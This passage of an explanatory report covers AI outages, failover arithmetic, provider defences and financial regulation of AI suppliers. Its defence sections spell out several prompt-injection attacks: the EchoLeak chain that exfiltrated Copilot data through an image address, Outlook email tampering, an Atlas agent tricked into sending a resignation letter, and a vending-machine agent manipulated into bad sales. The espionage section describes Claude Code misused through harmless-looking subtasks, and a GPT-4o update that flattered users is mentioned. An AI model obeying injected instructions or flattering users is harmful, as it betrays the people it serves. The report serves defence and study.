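Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its highest count for ChatGPT in over a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The faults also reached people without an account at the affected company. Cursor, a coding tool that uses several providers' models, had problems for more than two hours and blamed Anthropic, according to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026). Duke University used its status page to tell staff and students about problems with both OpenAI's services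 and Claude that day.

Google's Gemini may also have had trouble. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) reports that outside monitoring found a shorter rise in failed requests to Gemini's API, but that Google's public status page listed no such incident.

### What Memphis explains

SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its machines, but did not name them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic was probably one of them. It rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), and Claude's fault began within minutes of Grok's.

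Anthropic's status updates, which Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces, fit this explanation fairly well. The list of affected models included Mythos, Fable and several versions of Opus, but not the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. A company that lost one of its several data centres might well lose only some of its models, but so might a company with a faulty program that only its larger models use.

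SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres for work on Grok, according to Constantin. The deal gave Anthropic all of the site's computing capacity, so Grok presumably runs mostly elsewhere. A fault at Colossus 1 would therefore not obviously stop both Grok and Anthropic's services, but a fault in a power supply or network link shared by several SpaceX sites could. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

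The other obvious explanations, failures at cloud or network providers, appeared unlikely. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no failures in their clouds, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

### Coincidence or a rush of users

The fault at OpenAI began more than an hour after the other two. Some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. People do switch services during outages. Rival services saw more activity during an earlier ChatGPT outage, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?*.

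OpenAI blamed the September fault on a routing error, which can overload a service without any extra users. OpenAI said that on 14 July a faulty change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small share of its machines, and many people could not load the site for about 40 minutes. A rush of users could have made the September error worse, but nobody has published traffic figures that would show whether it did. OpenAI has since marked its record of the September fault as having a published write-up.

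Coincidence is also possible, though unlikely. If each of three services were down 0.5% of the time, in two-hour outages at random moments, all three would be down together about once in 600 years. Real outages are probably not randomly timed, because engineers make most of their changes during working hours, when demand is also high. If all the outages fell within the busiest quarter of the week, the three would coincide about once in 38 years. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, also treated single outages as common and this combination as unusual. A link between at least two of the faults, most likely Claude's and Grok's, therefore seems more plausible than three separate accidents.

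### Ookla's count of disruption days

The research company Ookla counted how often people reported serious trouble with AI services. It used 471 days of American reports to Downdetector, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, and compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. A disruption day was one on which a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the results:

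| Quarter | Disruption days, all four services |
| --- | --- |
| January to March 2025 | 6 |
| October to December 2025 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 51 |

Two services with trouble on the same date count as two days, so the 51 are out of a possible 360, or about 14%.

Claude accounts for 39 of the 51. Without Claude, the total for early 2026 is 12, which is still at least as high as the year before but much less dramatic. Claude had almost no reports until the middle of July 2025, when its use grew. Those months lowered its median for the whole period, so its reports could easily reach ten times the median in 2026.

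Growth alone can also make a small fault count as a disruption day. Suppose one in a thousand affected users files a report, and a day needs 500 reports to count. A fault that affects 200,000 people produces 200 reports, too few to count. If the service grows to five times its size, the same fault affects a million people and produces 1,000 reports, enough to count, although the service is no less reliable.

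ChatGPT had four of the five worst days in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but only two disruption days in early 2026. This is partly because a service with many reports on a normal day needs a very large fault to reach ten times as many. The count of disruption days is therefore a poor way to rank providers. It also doesn't measure how long a fault lasted, and some reports may come from people whose own internet connection failed. It is reasonable evidence that more people are noticing AI outages, but not that the services have become eight times less reliable.

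Ookla analyst Luke Kehoe argued that AI is a deeper single point of failure than the cloud, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). A business that buys an AI service is exposed to failures of the underlying cloud and to the provider's own mistakes. This is true of any software that runs in a cloud, but AI providers add more parts that can fail, and they change those parts often.

### The arithmetic of failover

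Failover means switching to a second supplier when the first one fails. Its value depends mostly on how often both fail together:

time both are down = time in a year × (share of time down from common causes + share of time down from separate causes²)

Take two providers that are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, they are down together for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, which is 13 minutes. Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a common cause. They are then down together for about 4.4 hours because of that cause, plus 11 minutes by coincidence, for a total of about 4.6 hours. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any reliable service:

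| Arrangement | Time without AI in a year |
| --- | --- |
| One provider | 43.8 hours |
| Two providers, independent failures | 13 minutes |
| Two providers, a tenth of downtime from a common cause | 4.6 hours |
| Three providers, a tenth from a cause common to all | 4.4 hours |
| Two providers, a twentieth from a common cause | 2.4 hours |
| Two providers, a tenth from a common cause, and the switch fails one time in five | 12.4 hours |

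A second provider is still well worth having in every row. A third saves only about 11 more minutes, while halving the common cause saves more than two hours. The last row shows the risk for businesses that have never tested their backup, since frequent failures in switching to it lose more time than the common cause does.

On 3 September OpenAI's routing error alone lasted 34 minutes, and Claude was down the whole time. That overlap is more than twice the total expected in a year if the two services failed independently. One morning is not enough to establish the true rate, because overlaps are rare and long, and most years would have none.

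Failover can also make the backup provider fail. Suppose two providers each handle 100 million requests an hour and have capacity for 120 million. If one fails and a quarter of its requests move to the other, the second receives 125 million and may fail too. The risk grows as more businesses switch automatically, because software moves all their requests within seconds, whereas people switch gradually. Providers can protect themselves by keeping more spare capacity or by limiting how quickly they accept new traffic, but such limits may block businesses that need a backup.

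### What an accident shows an attacker

An attacker who wants to stop a service needs to know which component the rest depends on. Accidents show this without any effort by the attacker. They also show how many people lose the service and how long a repair takes.

In July 2026, OpenAI published accounts of several faults, including two that affected logins. On 21 July, unplanned maintenance by a supplier disrupted a login database. The models kept working, and people who had already signed in could use ChatGPT, but some others could not get into ChatGPT, the API platform or Codex (OpenAI, 2026). On 25 July, a faulty configuration update affected an internal service that also handles logins, and all three products had errors again, OpenAI reported. Anyone who read both accounts would learn that a login failure can affect many users even if the models are unaffected.

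The interruption on 23 July began when a supplier's network maintenance failed and cut traffic to and from one region. After service had recovered, the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, caused a second wave of disruption, according to OpenAI. The whole episode lasted nearly seven hours. An attacker might learn from this that a defence can also interrupt the service it protects.

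An accident does not prove that an outsider can reach the same component. To cause the same fault as the update of 25 July, an intruder would need access to the internal system that the update went through. Some shared components are more exposed, as the 2016 attack on Dyn showed. Dyn answered requests from the whole internet, so attackers could reach it without first getting into an internal system.

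Publishing less about failures would deprive customers of information they need. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses cannot judge their dependence on shared suppliers when providers don't explain overlapping failures. Secrecy would probably do little to stop attackers, because users can see for themselves when logins fail and which products stop together. If a provider fixes the weak component before describing the fault, it can inform customers without leaving attackers an easy target.

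### What a useful fallback needs

A business needs a second model that it has tested on its own work. Two models can give different answers to the same instructions, and a program that expects a reply in one format may stop working if it gets another. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check before they switch that their promises to customers, data-handling rules and industry requirements allow the replacement. They should also find every place where their software calls the old model, including settings that choose a model automatically. These checks take days, so a company has to do them in advance if it wants to switch during a three-hour outage. The second model may be vulnerable to some of the same attacks as the first, but this matters less when the fault is in a data centre.

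The second model should also run on separate infrastructure. Using two providers does not guarantee this, as the Memphis apology suggests. A customer can ask each provider which clouds and data centres it uses, but a provider that rents from several companies, as Anthropic does, may move work between them without notice. If both connections depend on one login service or one copy of LiteLLM in the business's own systems, a failure there can also stop both. An open-weight model on the business's own machines avoids most of these dependencies. It may be less capable, but the business could still use it during a provider's outage.

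Finally, people need a way to do the most important work without AI. Suppose an assistant answers seven out of ten customer enquiries and staff answer the rest. If the assistant stops, the staff have more than three times their usual work. They cannot do all of it, so the business has to decide in advance which enquiries can wait. It also has to make sure that staff can still find customers' records and handle the cases that the assistant normally takes. Practising occasionally for an hour with the assistant switched off would show whether staff can do this.

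## Defences run by the provider

Only the provider can change the AI service itself, though customers can prepare a fallback. The strongest argument for central operation is that the provider repairs the service once, and every customer's next request uses the repaired version. By contrast, many owners of computers infected with the Code Red worm were slow to install Microsoft's patch.

A central provider can also spread the cost of expensive defences across many users. A $50 million security project costs about four cents for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while few of the businesses that use ChatGPT could pay for such a project alone. The provider also sees attacks on all its customers, so it can use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the rest. But customers have to trust the provider to do this work well, and they often have no way to check.

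### Central repair of Copilot

In January 2025 the company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how an outsider could have used it to steal a company's data with a single email:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains a prompt injection.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and finds the email along with confidential files.
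3. Copilot follows the injected instructions and puts confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the information in it, to the attacker.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Three safeguards should have prevented the theft. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections missed the email because it read like an ordinary request to a person. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but not links written in one particular format. The employee's browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from anywhere.

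Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Four months is a long time to leave such a flaw open, but the order of events helped. Suppose a flaw affects a million customers. A provider takes 120 days to repair its service and announces the flaw afterwards. A traditional software maker publishes a patch after only 30 days, but in every 30 days after that, only half of the remaining customers install it:

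| Method | Customer-days at risk before the announcement | Customer-days at risk after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central repair after 120 days | 120 million | None |
| Published patch after 30 days | 30 million | About 43 million |

When the provider repairs a flaw centrally, customers are vulnerable for longer in total than with a published patch, but only while few people know about the flaw. Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw while many customers are still vulnerable.

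This advantage shrinks if the provider is slow. The security company Varonis reported a flaw called CoSnitch in the consumer version of Copilot in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations University. Users could not fix the flaw themselves during those eight months. The attack could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory that remained after a password change, and users had to find and delete them by hand.

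A repair may also block one route and leave the underlying weakness in place. On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, reported ReLeak, a set of three more ways to steal data through Copilot with an email that nobody had to open. In one, Microsoft's Bing search engine fetched the image that carried the stolen information. In another, Copilot created a document containing a web address, which Microsoft's own systems then opened. The third broke out of the closed-off area where Copilot runs programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft had repaired all three by mid-November and that Cato knew of no affected customers. But the researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak.

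Two of Håkon Måløy's 2026 findings show that a provider cannot always fix a flaw in its central service alone. One was that a web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory, which then carried over between the user's web and work sessions. Microsoft fixed this for every tenant, and customers did not have to act, iTnews reported.

The other finding concerned Copilot in Outlook. Hidden instructions in an outsider's email could make Copilot change meeting times in a daily summary, put internal material into a reply to the attacker, or report a cyberattack that had not happened. In *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*, published on 14 July, Microsoft tells customers to switch on a setting that tags email from outside the organisation. Its defence uses the tag to decide which messages to isolate before Copilot reads them. A company stays vulnerable if its administrator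 never reads the notice, as Outlook users did if they never downloaded the 2000 update.

Microsoft pays for a central repair, though the Outlook repair also requires some work from each customer's administrator. For a flaw that existed only on its own servers, Microsoft publishes a short notice, such as *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, stating that it has already fixed the problem and that users have nothing to do. Customers cannot inspect the repair or search Microsoft's records for earlier attacks, so they depend mainly on researchers who attack the service again, as the ReLeak team did. No central repair yet covers the whole class of attack behind Måløy's Word worm.

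Customers can now check for changes to Copilot's memory themselves. In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation stated that these changes left no entry in its audit logs, according to the security blog Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. By June, Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) described records of memory updates that a customer's security staff can search.

### A faulty update and staged release

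When a provider can send fixes to all its customers at once, a faulty update can harm all of them too. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These were under 1% of the total, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

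No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update required Falcon to use 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing piece from memory, and because it runs at the core of Windows, the mistake crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had passed the file because they also contained an error.

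CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on restart before they could receive the correction. Staff had to go to each one, start it in a special mode and delete the file. An AI provider can usually recover from a bad change more easily, by restoring the old version on its own machines.

The usual protection is staged release, which means sending an update to a small group first and continuing only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the main program, but it sent files like this one, which describe new threats, to everyone at once so that protection would arrive quickly. It has since released these files in stages and given customers some control over when they receive them.

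Staged release works best for faults that are obvious within minutes. The change that made GPT-4o flatter its users caused no crashes, and OpenAI took several days to withdraw it. An intruder who controlled the update channel could prepare a change that behaved normally until everyone had it. Staging a security fix also leaves most customers unprotected until the later stages, so a provider has to decide whether the flaw or a rushed fix is more dangerous.

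Staged release takes the provider extra time and testing, but customers bear most of the harm from a bad update. A business that installs software on its own computers can test an update on a few of them first. Users of a hosted chatbot cannot do this, though API customers can often keep using a fixed version of a model while they test its successor.

### Training models against attack

OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, is the largest known attempt to make models themselves resist prompt injection. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how it learned by playing against other models:

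1. The training system chooses a task, such as answering an email, and a piece of outside text that GPT-Red may alter.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defending model send out private data. It writes an injection, tests it on the defender and revises it.
3. The system rejects the attack if GPT-Red changed anything that a real attacker could not have reached.
4. The final injection goes into the task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task.
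5. Both models learn from the result, and the process repeats.

The defender has to complete the task because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training the attacker against many defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injections than its best model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

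OpenAI calls an injection direct when it comes in a chat message and tries to override the instructions of the company running the chatbot. The attacks on Copilot were indirect, because they arrived in emails and documents. The results for indirect attacks are good but less striking. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on strong attacks and kinds of task that they had kept out of its training, and it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. These tests were deliberately hard, and grading errors made a perfect score impossible in some of them. Even so, a failure rate of 0.05% on one test and at least 11% on others suggests that a model learns to resist familiar attacks better than unfamiliar ones.

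GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In a copy of the public prompt injection competition, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. In another test, after practising on a simulation, it persuaded an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues warn, however, that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

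GPT-Red has had less training on attacks hidden in images or spread over several messages, and on jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 may therefore resist these less well than its best results suggest. Attackers can also read about these gaps.

A provider has some lasting advantages over outside attackers. It can see its model's private reasoning, which it hides from users, and it can spend far more on computing. In December 2025, an earlier attacking model found that an email could make the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to every Atlas user, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

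OpenAI pays for this work, and training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent main models. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red because criminals could use it. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating its tests. They can still attack the finished models, as participants in public competitions do. Customers who stay on an older version of a model to avoid unexpected changes do not benefit from the new training.

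### Limits on what agents can do

Training makes a successful injection less likely, and a provider can also limit what happens when one succeeds. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three abilities in an agent: reading private data, taking in text from strangers, and sending information out. EchoLeak needed all three: Copilot could read confidential files, the attacker's email supplied the instructions, and the image address carried the information out.

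Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but each costs the user something:

| What the agent lacks | Example | What the user gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data | A browser agent that is not signed in to any account | Help with email, orders and bookings |
| Text from strangers | An assistant that reads only approved company files | Help with incoming mail and the web |
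| A way to send data out | An assistant that cannot send messages or open outside addresses | Tasks that the assistant could have finished by itself |

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this by advising developers to give an agent at most two of the three abilities unless a person supervises it. Meta broadens the third ability to include changing things, such as deleting files, because an injection can do damage without stealing data. OpenAI likewise advises Atlas users to let the agent work without signing in when possible, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to do whatever their email requires.

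Embrace The Red argues that the provider can firmly control only how data leaves a product like Copilot, because the product is meant to read private files and incoming mail. ChatGPT and Google's assistant, for example, use an index of public web pages to decide which addresses they may open automatically. An address that contains a stolen password will not be in the index, so this prevents large thefts. Small amounts of information can still leak, since the choice of which public page to open can convey information. The provider also has to find every route by which data can leave, and ReLeak used three that Microsoft had missed.

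A more thorough design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the March invoice to the address in Ann's latest email:

1. The main model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find Ann's latest email, get the address from it, and send the invoice there.
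2. The second model reads the email and returns the address. It cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before the invoice goes out, the software applies fixed rules. One rule might require the user's approval if an address came from an outsider's email.

An injection in Ann's email can make the second model return a false address. The injection cannot add a step, such as forwarding the whole mailbox, because the main model never reads the email. The rules deal with the false address.

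Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of realistic office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection. It also typically used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. A business that pays $10,000 a month for an agent's tokens would therefore pay roughly $27,000 to $28,000 with CaMeL.

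The guarantees depend on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write for every tool. If the rules require approval too often, users will start to approve everything. CaMeL also does not prevent an injection from corrupting text. If a user asks for a report based on an infected document, the second model could still halve the figures and copy the hidden instructions, as Copilot did for Måløy.

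The customer probably bears most of the burden of a defence based on fixed rules, through higher bills and tasks that the agent cannot do. But this defence is easier to check than a trained model, because a specialist can read a rule and work out what it forbids. Nobody can yet tell from a model's parameters which prompt injections will work against it.

### Holding less data

Providers can limit how much an intruder could steal by deleting conversations sooner. If a provider keeps conversations for 30 days instead of three years, an intruder who copies everything gets about one thirty-sixth as much, assuming steady use. However, users lose their old conversations, and the provider loses records it could have used for training or for investigating abuse.

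A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied until late September and did not cover OpenAI's version for large organisations. Users could not have prevented this, and they generally cannot check that a provider has deleted anything. Business customers can ask for an independent audit of a provider's procedures and perhaps a sample of its records.

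Providers can also limit a loss by encrypting each customer's data with a separate key, so that an intruder who obtains one key can read only that customer's data. This protection is weaker if one employee account or program can use all the keys. Short-lived access keys that nobody can renew could have shortened the theft through Drift, in which the thieves used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Customers can easily test this defence by trying an expired key.

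Sealed processing goes further by preventing even the provider's staff from reading a request. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. When an iPhone needs a larger model than it can run, it encrypts the request so that only certain Apple servers can read it. A server processes the request, sends back the answer and deletes the data. Apple's engineers cannot log in to a running server, even to fix a fault.

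Apple also makes the system unusually easy to check. It publishes the software that runs on these servers and lists each version in a public log that it cannot secretly alter. An iPhone sends data only to servers that can prove they run a version in the log. Outside researchers can examine the software, and Apple offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws. They still have to trust Apple's chips, which are much harder to inspect. Apple pays for the special servers and gives up the ability to learn from users' requests. Google announced a similar system in November 2025.

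Sealed processing protects against a curious employee or a thief inside the provider. It does not protect against prompt injection, because a model on a sealed server would follow the instructions in a malicious email just as it would on an ordinary server.

### Protecting model weights

A provider cannot delete the weights of a model while it offers that model to users, so it has to guard them. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in the RAND Corporation report *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a supplier. They defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop:

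| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and malicious employees | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require government help. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people use them, and paying outsiders to try to steal them.

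Model weights are very large, so a provider can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic, which would not work for something as small as a password. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a terabyte of weights in just over two hours. If the provider limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes more than nine days, and staff have much longer to notice. The limit has little effect on normal service because a model's answers are small compared with its weights.

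The provider pays for this protection, and higher security levels also slow its own researchers down. But a theft could harm many people who are not its customers, for example if the thief uses the model to attack them, so a provider may spend less on security than would be best for society. The public mostly has to accept a company's own statement about its security level, since publishing the details would help thieves. Government specialists or independent testers could check the statement without publishing those details.

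### Watching for abuse

A provider can watch how people use its models and close the accounts of those who misuse them. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few. The group told Claude the work was security testing and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

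Anthropic could see the accounts behind all the attacks, whereas each victim would have seen only the attack on itself. Over about ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Microsoft similarly had to look across many customers' email to find the 31 companies that were planting recommendations in AI assistants. But Anthropic acted only after some of the intrusions had succeeded, and the attackers could look for another model.

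Watching for rare abuse means examining a great many innocent conversations. Suppose users have 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are part of an attack, and an automatic filter catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

| | Conversations a day | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of an attack | 1,000 | 990 |
| Innocent | 99,999,000 | About 100,000 |

Only about 1% of the flagged conversations are part of an attack. If people reviewed them all, they would read roughly 100,000 innocent users' conversations a day, some about health or legal troubles. Anthropic's Clio system reduces this problem by using a model to group and summarise conversations, so analysts can look for patterns without reading individual chats. Someone usually still has to look at what a user did before acting against their account.

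Monitoring also conflicts with holding less data. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep conversations for up to two years if its filters had flagged them. A provider that seals its processing as Apple does can see much less of what its users do, so it has to rely on filters inside the sealed system and may miss attacks spread over many requests.

The provider pays for the staff and filters, while users lose some privacy and some have their accounts wrongly blocked. Security researchers are especially likely to lose access, because their work resembles an attack. Outsiders can check very little about how well these defences work, because providers choose which cases to publish and nobody outside can count the attacks that providers miss.

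None of these defences works against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, as the Toronto worm did on the computers it captured. Bruce Schneier predicted in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that monitoring by AI companies would become "increasingly irrelevant" as people became able to run powerful models themselves. That seems right for attacks that open-weight models can already carry out. Monitoring still matters for attacks that need the most capable models, because the best open-weight models remain some months behind. Providers can use those months to help defenders find and fix flaws first.

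## Financial regulation and insurance of shared AI suppliers

A provider decides how much to spend on most of these defences, and its customers can check few of them. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union have begun to supervise some of the technology suppliers that many banks and insurers share. By early December 2026 they had brought the largest cloud companies under supervision, but no company that mainly develops AI models. Insurers are trying to limit what they would owe if one provider's failure harmed thousands of their policyholders at once.

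### What a single bank cannot see

Suppose one bank answers customers with provider A's model. A second bank buys fraud detection from a software company that uses the same model, and a third hires a call centre that uses it too. Each bank can read its own contracts but not the others', and the second and third may not know that their suppliers use A. If A's service fails, all three banks have trouble on the same day.

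Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that individual firms can neither see such a shared dependency nor remove it with their own controls. The first bank could leave A, but it would still be waiting for payments from the other two. Finding the common supplier requires comparing every firm's contracts, which a regulator can demand to see.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 financial firms in 2026 and found that 86% used AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest model providers accounted for 54% of firms' reported relationships with model providers, and the three largest cloud companies for 79% of those with cloud providers. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

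### The British and European regimes

Britain's Critical Third Parties regime dates from a 2023 law. The EU's equivalent is part of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025.

| | Britain | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who designates suppliers | HM Treasury, the finance ministry, after consulting regulators and suppliers | The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities together |
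| Designated suppliers | 9 | 19 |
| Suppliers' main duties | Test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents | Report regularly to supervisors and cooperate with yearly risk analyses |
| Supervisors' powers | Demand information, and make and enforce rules for these suppliers | Examine suppliers' risk management and inspect their premises |

HM Treasury considers how many firms depend on a supplier, how important the service is, and what else could make a failure spread. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then supervise the supplier jointly. They oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

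ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU authorities start from registers in which every financial firm lists its technology contracts. The authorities can compare these registers across firms, which no single bank can do, but they may still miss a supplier's own suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) notes that the resulting list of critical providers omits some companies that arguably qualify, and that a global outage occurred on the day the authorities published it.

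Both systems still make each bank responsible for coping without a supplier. British firms must decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. Under DORA, a financial firm's contracts with technology suppliers must cover incident notices, disaster recovery, the return of data, audits and the right to leave. For critical services, suppliers must also take part in tests in which specialists imitate real attackers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026). An AI developer that sells to EU banks must therefore accept many of these duties by contract, even though no regulator has designated it.

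Mandatory reporting has already produced figures that no single firm could have collected. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about a third affected more than one country. The main causes were system failures and events outside the firm, including failures at suppliers, while only 10% concerned cybersecurity, according to National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA* (2026).

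### AI developers and the lists

HM Treasury's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies belonging to Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. That November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply investment software, market data and payment systems (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The 19 suppliers the EU named in November 2025 also include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg.

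Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said on 2 December that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future and were interested in joining, but he gave no date (Reuters, *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*).

The gap is somewhat smaller than it appears from the lists. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models themselves, and many businesses use other companies' models through those three companies' clouds. Supervisors can therefore examine some of the machines and connections that AI services use. But they probably learn little this way about how OpenAI or Anthropic protects a model, or when either might withdraw one.

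In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises HM Treasury and the financial regulators, had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, and said it was unclear why HM Treasury had been so slow. The Bank of England's deputy governor rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened, and wrote that an AI provider could be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability (Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

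The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, grew more worried during the year. In April it found no sign that firms were using advanced AI in a way that endangered the system, though it expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly. In July, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that rapid progress in AI had significantly increased the risks from cyberattacks and technical failures. The banking trade body UK Finance notes that the committee's concerns included the leading AI providers, and that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in June was a shutdown of this kind. In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that common technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together.

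HM Treasury has a reasonable case for waiting to designate AI developers. Only 2% of the firms in the 2026 survey had given agents broad autonomy, so losing a model today would more often slow staff down than stop payments. But the first designations came about three years after the 2023 law. Adding an AI developer could be faster now that the system exists, but supervision will still start late if HM Treasury waits until banks cannot work without one.

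### The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The EU's AI Act applies to AI developers directly, whoever their customers are. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and to give both the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

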